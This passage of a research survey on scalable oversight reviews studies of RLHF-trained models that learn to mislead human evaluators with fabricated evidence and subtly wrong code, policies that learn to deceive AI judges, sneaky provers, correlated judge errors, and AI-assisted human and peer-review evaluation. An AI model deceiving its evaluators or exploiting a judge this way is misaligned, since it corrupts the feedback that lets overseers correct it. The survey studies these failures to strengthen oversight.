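For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset, because evaluators in a pilot study had usually written two or three simple tests. This reward predicted human verdicts almost as well as one person's verdicts predicted another's.

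Thirty-five people then judged the reading answers, with the passage in front of them and three minutes for each. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs, which they could run, with ten minutes for each. None of the evaluators had an AI assistant.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after training | Mistaken verdicts, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
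| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted wrong answers more often after training, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programs. With the task-specific reward model, their judgments became less accurate than chance. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved and the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often.

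### How the answers persuaded people

Before training, the reading model's arguments often undermined its wrong answers, for example by defending one choice at the start and the other at the end. After training, its arguments were consistent and its made-up evidence was more convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had fabricated. Evaluators also became surer of their wrong judgments, and more of them approved wrong reading answers with complete confidence.

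The trained programming model made fewer of the errors that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Its code was harder to follow, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and its wrong programs could pass all of those tests. In one pair of wrong programs, the trained model's passed only 26.8% of the dataset's tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's, but only the untrained model's program failed the evaluators' tests.

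Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long, so these weaknesses don't originate in RLHF. Training rewards the policy for exploiting them. An assistant could counter some of them, for example by checking a quotation against the passage or proposing a test the evaluator hadn't thought of. But an evaluator who accepts a policy's claim because it sounds authoritative may accept an assistant's critique for the same reason.

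Wen and colleagues also tried an automatic detector that reads a model's internal activity. The technique had almost perfectly spotted bad programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but on their own model it did little better than chance. Similarly, a critic that does well on planted flaws may not do as well on the flaws that training produces.

### Doubts about the reading experiment

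Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found that the reading model hadn't seen most of each passage. The training program cut the text to 482 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), although the passages averaged about 5,000. They had GPT-4o compare the short and full versions, and it judged that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reading model could therefore seldom determine the right answer. The reward model saw none of the passage, so it could only assess whether an argument sounded good.

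Wen told Chandna and colleagues that leaving out the passage was deliberate, because the human judges in Khan and colleagues' debate experiment hadn't read the whole story either. They reply that those judges had other aids that the reward model lacked.

They then reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer Llama model that saw the full passages and could reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the models for the other two settings. They dispute that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF, but not that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

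The human verdicts are still informative, because people accepted more wrong answers from the trained model. But in the reading experiment, neither the policy nor the reward model could determine what was true, so the 24-point rise there is a poor estimate for a policy that could have earned the reward by answering correctly.

The programming result has fewer problems. Its reward came from running the code. But the training program cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. With only ten evaluators, the rise in mistaken verdicts was barely statistically significant. No evaluator had an assistant in either task, so the experiment shows why evaluators may need help but doesn't test whether an assistant would have helped them.

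### AI judges under the same pressure

Later experiments tested AI judges in much longer training runs than people could supervise. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate the scores of a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b. Some gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. On a fixed set of answers, the best judges of the two kinds agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally well, scoring 88 and 89, where 100 is perfect agreement.

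Policies trained on the judges that answered immediately got nearly perfect scores from those judges, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Using larger judges of this kind delayed the problem but didn't prevent it. Policies trained on the judges that reasoned scored well with gpt-oss-120b too, but when the researchers read the outputs, they found that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had learned to deceive judges instead of doing what users asked. The same deception worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred the Llama model's creative writing to a baseline model's about 90% of the time.

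A judge's agreement on a fixed test is therefore weak evidence of how reliable it will be when a policy is trained against it. A stronger judge isn't a safe substitute for ground truth either, because a policy can learn to fool a judge it has never trained against.

Liu and colleagues' judges had no critic to help them. Kenton and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing assistance under this pressure. They trained a policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, to solve competition-style mathematics problems. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged each solution eight times, and the policy's reward was the share of favourable verdicts. In the assisted version, the policy also played a critic that earned a reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed the same throughout, much as a person would, while the critic improved along with the policy. The researchers used reference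 answers as ground truth only for measurement.

Without a critic, the judge's verdicts became less accurate as training went on, and the policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the policy's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. A policy rewarded for truly correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the truth. Keeping accuracy near its peak matters more than raising the peak, because developers without ground truth can't tell when to stop training.

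Some of this stability may come from slower training. To keep the two roles in balance, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the solution role. By any given step, the policy with a critic had therefore received less training that could reward fooling the judge. Slower training alone is less likely to explain the higher peak.

In early runs, the critic's critiques kept getting longer, and it won on almost every problem, even when the solution was sound, because the judge favored longer critiques. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which may also prevent a critic from explaining a complicated flaw. They expect critics to exploit the judge unless developers add a limit like this. They also report that a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) raised the policy's accuracy but taught the critic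 to win with spurious objections.

The judge in these experiments was only modestly weaker than the policy it was judging. It could solve 67% of the problems itself, and the policy reached about 75%. The result is encouraging for a judge slightly weaker than its policy, but it doesn't show what would happen with a much weaker one.

### Training for solutions that are easy to check

Developers can also train the model to write answers in which flaws are easier to see. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, first trained a model of the GPT-4 family without this aim, rewarding it only for correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution judged them more slowly and less accurately than the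 original model's solutions.

In their alternative, a small verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model, the prover, then tries to convince it in two roles. The "helpful" prover should write correct solutions and the "sneaky" prover wrong ones that look correct. The verifier next trains on a mixture that includes these new solutions, and another round begins. The prover's reward is

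s × V if V > 0, and −1 otherwise

V is how much more convincing the verifier finds the solution than the prover's average attempt at that problem in the same role. The sign s is +1 if the solution suits the role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and −1 otherwise. A helpful prover therefore loses reward for a convincing wrong solution, whereas ordinary RLHF would reward that solution.

Over several rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and contractors could judge its solutions as reliably as the original model's. The verifier also became harder to fool. The sneaky prover's mistakes grew subtler, and contractors caught fewer of them, though that finding comes from a pilot study whose design Kirchner and colleagues call flawed. If the finding holds, people and small verifiers share some weaknesses. The verifiers would then be useful stand-ins for people, but a policy trained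 to fool them could also learn to fool people.

The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become more robust from round to round, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that some verifiers are too weak to check the work, and that a prover very similar to its verifier can predict the verifier's mistakes, but they can't rule out that the method would have worked in both cases with better settings.

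Legible solutions were also less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the original tax at 20 points, with 60% accuracy instead of 80%. They avoid it by training a solver only to be correct and having a separate translator rewrite its solution so that a small verifier can check it. On a similar set of problems, the solver reached 57.0% accuracy and the translated solutions 56.9%, while their version of the original game reached only 22.3%. That version didn't let the prover reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its low score. The models and the verifier were small, and Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to judge.

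Both methods need ground truth during training to determine whether a solution suits its role. Kirchner and colleagues hope that legibility learned on problems with known answers will carry over to others, but they trained on only one dataset. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) replaces verdicts with a collection of good answers. A judge learns to distinguish these from the policy's answers while the policy learns to write answers that the judge mistakes for them, so the judge keeps adapting as the policy changes. The results suggest that current models can provide a useful reward this way, although someone still has to supply the good answers.

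### Errors that critic and policy share

Training favours the mistakes that a critic shares with the policy, because the critic doesn't report them. How much this matters depends on how far the two models' errors overlap. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures the overlap with a formula of the form

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

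In the simplest version, agreement means that both models are right or both are wrong. Suppose that a policy and a critic each answer 90% of questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they instead agree on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, and the critic is wrong on 55% of the questions that the policy gets wrong, rather than 10%. Two critics with the same overall accuracy can therefore miss very different shares of a policy's errors. The paper's own measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models give and how confident they are.

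Nine judge models gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Part of that correlation reflects real quality, since accurate models resemble accurate judges, but a weaker relation remained for every judge after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen model scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the questions (41% against 51%). The study can't show that similarity caused the favouritism, and it measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

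*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same overlap in a larger sample of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs.

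Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models' answers by comparing them with their own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones, because a judge whose own answer is wrong marks the right one as a mistake. Training a stronger policy on such grades would teach it to give the judge's wrong answer on those questions.

Adding more judges helps less than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. A standard formula for the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth gives

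n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

which matches their estimate. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single judge did better than the whole panel, because the others mostly repeated one another's mistakes.

All these overlaps come from answers by models that had not been trained against the judges. Such training removes the errors that any judge on the panel reliably catches, so an overlap measured beforehand would be too optimistic. Developers would need to measure it again on the trained model's outputs.

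### What would show that assistance survives training

Selection alone can raise the missed-flaw rate, so the number of undetected flaws per output is a more informative measure. Assistance remains effective under optimization if that number keeps falling as training continues, for both serious and minor flaws, while the false-alarm rate stays level. Outputs must be judged against ground truth that neither the policy nor the assistant can influence. If approval keeps rising after correctness has stopped improving, the policy is learning to persuade its evaluators.

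The most demanding test would use problems that the policy can't solve, because every approval of its answers would be a mistake. In the selection example, one round of training raises the approval rate for such answers from 16% to 46% when the assistant stays the same. If the rate stayed at 16% through long training, the assistant would have to be improving fast enough to offset the selection of subtler flaws. Kenton and colleagues' stable judge is a partial result of this kind in mathematics, but nobody has yet shown this with human evaluators.

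## Non-experts with AI help, compared with experts

Most studies with human evaluators leave out training and test whether people with AI help can judge work they couldn't judge alone. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test this, called sandwiching. The model is sandwiched between non-experts, who lack some of its knowledge or skills, and experts, who can still tell when it is wrong.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) gives Cotra's example of medical advice. A language model was trained on more medical research than any doctor has read, but also on a lot of discredited research and uninformed posts. People without medical training try to get only sound advice from it, without asking a doctor or consulting medical literature. Doctors take part only at the end, when they score the result. The closer the non-experts'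 verdicts are to the doctors', the more successful the method. Researchers can repeat this until they have a method that works the first time, without correction from experts.

### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, ran the first such experiment in a simplified form, with answer keys in place of experts. One task used MMLU, a set of exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions on stories of about 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that was too short to read the whole story. Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter model and then another 100 alone.

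| | Exam questions | Timed questions about stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined votes of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (for stories, readers without a time limit) | about 90% | 93.5% |

AI help closed a little over half of the gap between unaided non-experts and experts. Participants with help also did better than the model alone, which is encouraging because they could not have done so by only copying its answers. They said they learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They also restarted the chat and asked again to see whether the answer changed.

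The experiment was small, and its multiple-choice format was far simpler than most real oversight. The researchers excluded one person from each group because they had scored 84% and 89% alone and so were hardly non-experts. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which real overseers would not. Their confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. When the combined vote on an exam question had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

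People can also outscore a model without evaluating anything it tells them. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40% of four-choice questions and guesses the rest, for a score of 55%. A model is right 60% of the time, both overall and on the questions this person doesn't know. If the person answers the questions they know and copies the model on the others, they score 40% + 0.6 × 60% = 76%, almost exactly the result on exam questions.

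*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the 2022 conversations and found signs of this strategy. On exam questions, participants were less likely to be right if they had sent the model more than one message. There was no such pattern on questions about stories. Harder questions would also lead to longer conversations, so the evidence is only suggestive. If the explanation is right, though, the advantage will disappear as models' knowledge comes to include whatever their evaluators know.

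### When people are ahead of the model

Non-experts benefited most from AI help on a task where the model had failed completely. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had 30 programmers repair programs that GPT-4 had written for contest problems. Eleven were experts, six of them medallists in national or international olympiads. An assistant used examples of what had helped earlier programmers to split each program into smaller functions without changing its behaviour. In one program, it put two special cases in separate functions, and people quickly noticed that a third was missing.

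Non-experts repaired 30.0% of the programs without AI help and 63.3% with it, compared with 56.7% for unaided experts. The non-experts gained most on the hardest problems. The same help raised the experts' repair rate to 90%, so they stayed 26.7 points ahead. People were no better than chance at guessing which version of a program would be easier to repair, while GPT-3.5 guessed correctly 62.5% of the time after seeing examples.

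The researchers removed every program that already worked and asked participants to debug the rest. Participants had no reason to approve a wrong program, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people would notice a flaw they hadn't been told to expect.

In Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, Jain and colleagues found that people were more accurate than the AI fact-checker on the sentences where it was least confident. The AI judged 87.7% of all sentences correctly, more than the average person did. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it scored 60.5% and unaided people scored 69.3%. Showing people its search results and quoted evidence raised their accuracy on these sentences to 73.3%. Accuracy over the whole set rose to 91.3% when a majority vote of people with this evidence decided these sentences and the AI decided the rest. This worked because the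 AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy.

### When the two are closer to level

Shi and colleagues collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 AI safety items, such as whether an agent's plan was dangerous or a model was being deceptive. Panels of three people scored 62.5% without help. Anthropic's Sonnet scored 65.3% and Google's Gemini about 63%.

People and models made different mistakes. The panels were right on 12.7% of items where Sonnet was wrong, so choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have given 78.0% accuracy. Nobody found a reliable way to do this. The researchers tried 260 combinations of settings for choosing between the human and AI answers, and even with the best rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better source alone.

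Giving the panels AI help achieved little more. They scored 61.7% when Sonnet gave them three candidate answers, each with a short reason. They scored 64.5% with another method, in which Gemini broke the task into parts and was supposed to leave the uncertain ones to people. But on one set of questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

The tasks in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) included graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, on which panels of non-experts scored 44.3% and GPT-5-mini scored 68.2%. The researchers tested help only on the questions in each subject where the model was least confident. On these, seeing the model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the model alone. Dividing questions into parts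 helped with reading and searching but not with detecting deception, perhaps because the parts were about the topic of a conversation, not whether the AI was acting deceptively.

### When the adviser is well ahead

Recchia and colleagues chose questions on law, medicine and Lojban that most people couldn't answer. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI model's answer was right on exactly three of every four. In their first study, 192 people answered an average of 55% of questions correctly on their own and 71% after chatting with an OpenAI model. The assisted score was still significantly below the model's 75%.

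In the second study, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online. They averaged 74%. The average was 73% when GPT-4 also suggested points to research, and also 73% for a separate group of ten people who researched the questions without any AI. Time and internet access therefore nearly closed the gap on their own, and the AI added no measurable improvement. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, but a group of ten is too small to show that seeing the answers lowered scores.

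Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, created a much larger gap by hiding the stories from human judges, as Khan and colleagues later did with AI debaters. Most of the debaters were experienced members of New York University's debate team, standing in for future AI systems. At first, the judges could do little better than guess between two answers. They chose correctly 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after questioning a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The researchers estimated that perfect judging would score about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had faulty answers.

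When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges scored 78% after debates and 80% with a single adviser. Judges therefore seemed to do better with more skilled debaters but worse with a more skilled single adviser. But these judges, like those in Khan and colleagues' study, lacked information rather than skill.

Non-experts with AI help can outperform experts and still do worse than the AI alone. In Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices who could consult several models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores were available, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. But the models alone often beat the novices using them. When a model is better than experts, a novice can reach expert level by copying its answers,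 so reaching that level is a poor measure of oversight.

### Does the benefit grow with the gap?

The table sorts these results by the AI's lead over unaided people, in percentage points. If people copied every AI answer, their benefit would equal that lead and the last column would be zero.

| Study and task | AI's lead over unaided people | Assistance benefit | Assisted people's lead over AI alone |
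|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, non-experts repairing programs | −30 | +33 | +63 |
| Jain and colleagues, uncertain sentences | −9 | +4 | +13 |
| Shi and colleagues, help from Gemini | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| Recchia and colleagues, online research | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| Shi and colleagues, help from Sonnet | +3 | −1 | −4 |
| Bowman and colleagues, exams | +8 | +18 | +10 |
| Xu and colleagues, uncertain questions | +9 | +10 | +1 |
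| Bowman and colleagues, stories | +18 | +28 | +10 |
| Recchia and colleagues, chat only | +20 | +16 | −4 |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | +43 | +34 | −9 |

When the AI outperforms people, its help tends to benefit them more as the gap widens, mainly because they gain more by following a better adviser. However, they tend to add less to the AI's own performance. They add the most where they start ahead of the AI, and at the two widest gaps they do worse than the AI alone. The 2022 experiment is the main exception, and its participants may have had knowledge the model lacked. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 earlier experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) that found a similar pattern. When people were better than the AI, teams usually outperformed both the people alone and the AI alone, but when the AI was better, teams usually did worse than the AI alone.

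The comparison is still too rough to establish a trend. Some studies scored individuals and others scored panels, some questions had two possible answers and others had four or more, and the models span four years. The gap between non-experts and experts also varies, since a non-expert may lack access to a text, enough time, or years of training.

The choice of tasks is another problem. Shi and colleagues kept only tasks on which a model scored below 70%, and Recchia and colleagues fixed their model's accuracy at 75%. These rules leave room for people to contribute, but they also keep the measured gap from growing as models improve. Researchers could keep finding moderate gaps while models pull far ahead on the tasks left out of the studies.

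### When the assistant is wrong

On the items that Sonnet got wrong, Shi and colleagues' panels were right 36.7% of the time without AI help and 20.6% with it. On the items that Gemini got wrong, the figures were 36.2% and 21.8%. Help made the panels more accurate on the items the AI got right, so their overall scores barely changed.

Panels with AI help also missed more flaws on a task close to real oversight. When judging detailed plans for AI agents, unaided panels failed to recognise 10.3% of the unsafe plans, compared with 18.8% for panels helped by Sonnet and 15.1% for those helped by Gemini. The comparison is observational, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of the increase.

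Hiding the model's ranking didn't stop people from choosing its wrong answers. Sonnet's three candidate answers appeared in random order, without confidence scores. When its top choice was wrong and another candidate was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on one dataset and 16% on another, well below chance. The wrong answers that a model ranks highest seem to be ones that people also find plausible.

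People can catch some of a model's errors by questioning it. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, each of the 192 participants had one question that the model originally got wrong, and 72 of them answered it correctly. In 20 of these cases, the model had simply switched to the right answer during the chat. In 40, or about a fifth of the 192, the participant drew out a contradiction or worked out the answer by probing. The researchers warn that people would find fewer contradictions in a more consistent model. Participants who first read AI arguments for both answers did better when the model was wrong, but did not do significantly better overall.

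After looking for evidence online, people in the second study became more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when the answers were wrong. A bonus of $15 per correct answer in the later round did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increased confidence to confirmation bias, since finding support for one of the AI's claims may have made people trust its conclusion too.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues found that 80 crowdworkers relied too much on wrong AI explanations while checking facts. Explanations both for and against a claim reduced this overreliance, but the workers did no significantly better than with a search engine. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 improved from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% after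 they heard a single adviser.

AI help seems safer when it supplies evidence, as in Jain and colleagues' study, or an opposing argument than when it supplies a verdict. By the last round of that study, showing people the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were when working alone.

Expertise can also lead people to reject correct AI advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), experienced tutors and people without tutoring experience assessed how tutors praised students. The experienced tutors often overrode correct AI advice, while the others followed it more consistently and gained more from it. People with AI help did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone.

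### When no expert is ahead

Once experts can no longer correct the model, researchers can't use sandwiching to tell a method that works from one that misleads everyone.

Suitable tasks are already getting harder to find. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty test sets to find eight, and often rejected sets because models scored almost perfectly on them. Xu and colleagues dropped a set of factual questions from part of their study because GPT-5-mini got 98.3% of them right. Zhang and colleagues cite a virology test on which the leading model outperformed 94% of experts, even within their own specialities. Researchers can still create a gap by hiding a text from people or limiting their time, but such experiments are weaker evidence about work that people couldn't understand even with the full text and ample time.

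Experts can't give a clear verdict on some questions, even long before a model overtakes them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of judging how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether another model is scheming. Splitting a hard judgment into parts helps if each part is easier than the whole, but experts may still disagree about some of the parts.

Specialists can sometimes provide a partial substitute. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes using their ability to rule out answers in their own fields. A heart specialist who can't diagnose a patient may still know that the cause isn't heart disease. If each question has K possible answers and the specialist rules out one of the wrong ones at random, then

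AI's accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × share of questions on which the specialist rules out the AI's answer

If each question has five possible answers and specialists rule out the AI's answer on 4% of questions, the AI's accuracy is 1 − 4 × 0.04 = 84%. Nobody has to know the right answers, but each specialist must be reliable within a field. The method identifies only a quarter of the AI's errors, so an evaluator still wouldn't know which of the remaining answers to reject.

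## Scientific papers and mathematical proofs at the edge of expert judgment

Experts struggle to judge some work long before AI models become better than they are. Reviewers of a scientific paper often disagree or run out of time, and a long proof can take a mathematician months to check. AI models have reviewed thousands of papers and written hundreds of proofs since late 2025, so some evidence now comes from real research as well as exam questions. But hardly any of it compares how experts judge the same work with and without AI help.

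### Preferred reviews and correct reviews

When a review is written, often nobody can tell whether it is right. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) sorted ten common reviewing criteria by how much ground truth reviewers have when they make their decision. Only completeness of reporting has fairly reliable ground truth, because a reader can see that something is missing. Technical correctness has some, though deeper errors may not be discovered until much later. Novelty, significance, clarity and fit with the journal have none.

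Researchers who compare human and AI reviews therefore have to choose between two imperfect measures. Asking people which review they prefer covers all the criteria but may reward a review for sounding thorough. Planting errors and counting how many each reviewer finds gives a more reliable score, but for a narrower range of flaws.

The best-known comparison of 2026 mostly measured preference. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, used 134 human reviews of 124 papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before journal submission. These human reviews were unusually good. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review's quality as high or very high. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers twice, once with only the manuscript and the human reviewers' instructions, and once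 with a specially written prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared the human and AI reviews without being told which was which.

King and Worthington report that judges ranked the AI review above the human one in 87% to 100% of pairs. The 100% figure comes from the AI judge, according to Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*. The 87% figure comes from three former journal editors, who chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments without knowing that an AI had written one review in each pair. If those judgments were independent, the editors' true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 95%.

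Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that AI models think alike, so an AI judge will tend to favour an AI review. King and Worthington anticipated part of this objection and had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. The AI reviews kept their advantage, as they did when the two reviews were of similar length, so the judge was probably not responding only to style or length. But two models, even from different companies, can also agree about which points are worth raising, and rewriting the prose doesn't remove that agreement.

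The editors' verdicts avoid this problem, but Li argues that they hadn't read the papers as closely as an author or dedicated reviewer would, so they couldn't judge a review's scientific depth. An editor can tell that a comment is specific and constructive without knowing whether it is true.

King and Worthington also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. The AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and cited no fabricated sources. This comparison is the strongest part of their evidence because it doesn't depend on which review anyone preferred. But it measures false alarms, and a review with no false claims can still miss the mistake that invalidates the paper.

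The instructions also asked reviewers to be comprehensive and help the author revise, and told them not to focus on whether a journal should accept the paper. AI models are good at producing long lists of useful suggestions, but an overseer has to decide whether to trust the work. King and Worthington didn't measure whether authors' revisions improved the papers. None of their reviewers worked with AI help, so the experiment compares two reviewers but doesn't measure whether AI assistance improves reviewing.

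### When authors and experts do the judging

Results are more mixed when the judges know the papers well. Li cites a study by Lemberger and colleagues (2026) in which authors rated human reviews higher than AI reviews on everything except clarity and politeness. He concedes that authors may favour whichever review means less work for them. King and Worthington cite two further comparisons with opposite results. Human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did on 119 articles in *BMJ Open*. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors rated the AI-written reviews higher on five of seven criteria, without knowing which reviews were AI-written.

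Asking experts about each criticism separately is more informative than asking for an overall preference. *CMU Paper Reviewer*, which presents an AI reviewing tool, had scientists judge every point in human and AI reviews. In a comparison of full reviews, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. This is far below 87%, but the model was older and the test was harder, since it compared the AI with the best human reviewer of each paper.

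The same project compared three AI reviewing tools on 78 papers. Multiplying each tool's precision by the number of points it raised gives roughly these figures per paper:

| Tool | Points raised | Precision | Good points | Bad points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU Paper Reviewer | 4.7 | 95.5% | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 11.1 | 59.8% | 6.6 | 4.5 |
| OpenAIReview | 18.6 | 57.6% | 10.7 | 7.9 |

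The last tool gives an editor more than twice as many good points as the first, but an editor who can't tell good points from bad is better off with the first. The choice of tool therefore depends on the evaluator's own skill, which becomes scarce as the capability gap widens.

### An AI review for every paper

AAAI, a large AI conference, received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and nearly tripled its reviewing committee to over 28,000 people. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers added one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review, alongside at least two human reviews. The AI reviews gave no scores or recommendations. Generating all of them took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

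Authors and committee members then rated reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising points the respondent hadn't considered. They scored 0.38 points worse for overemphasising minor issues and 0.22 worse for making technical errors of their own. The last result conflicts with King and Worthington's finding that AI reviews made fewer incorrect claims. But the AAAI reviews came from an earlier system, and the ratings reflect respondents' impressions rather than a check of each claim.

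Everyone knew which review was the AI's, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. Authors returned only 575 questionnaires about AI reviews, about one for every 40 papers. Authors were also more favourable than committee members, who had less reason to welcome advice on revising the paper.

The committee members' answers are closer to evidence about assisted judgment. Of those asked about the AI reviews, 46.6% agreed that the review had found something a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Yet only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not. The extra concerns may have been too minor to matter, or reviewers may have ignored serious ones.

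We can't tell from the conference which explanation is right, because every paper received an AI review. If the organisers had withheld the AI review from a random half of the papers, they could have compared the decisions on the two groups and, later, the errors found in each. The ICLR conference ran a randomised study in 2025, reported by Thakkar and colleagues (2026), but the AI there gave reviewers feedback on their reviews. Li accepts that this feedback helped, but a better-written review may still miss the same errors.

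### Errors planted in papers

Biswas and colleagues also tested their system on planted errors. They had a language model insert 783 flaws, one at a time, into papers from the previous year's conference, and another model judged whether each review identified the flaw. The AAAI system examined a paper in five stages, each devoted to one kind of flaw, then wrote a review, criticised it and revised it. For each kind of flaw, the table compares the stage responsible with the final review and with a review written from a single prompt.

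| Kind of flaw | Found by single prompt | Found by the responsible stage | Found by final review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story (how the paper frames its problem) | 35% | 67% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 52% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 67% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 53% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 61% | 64% |

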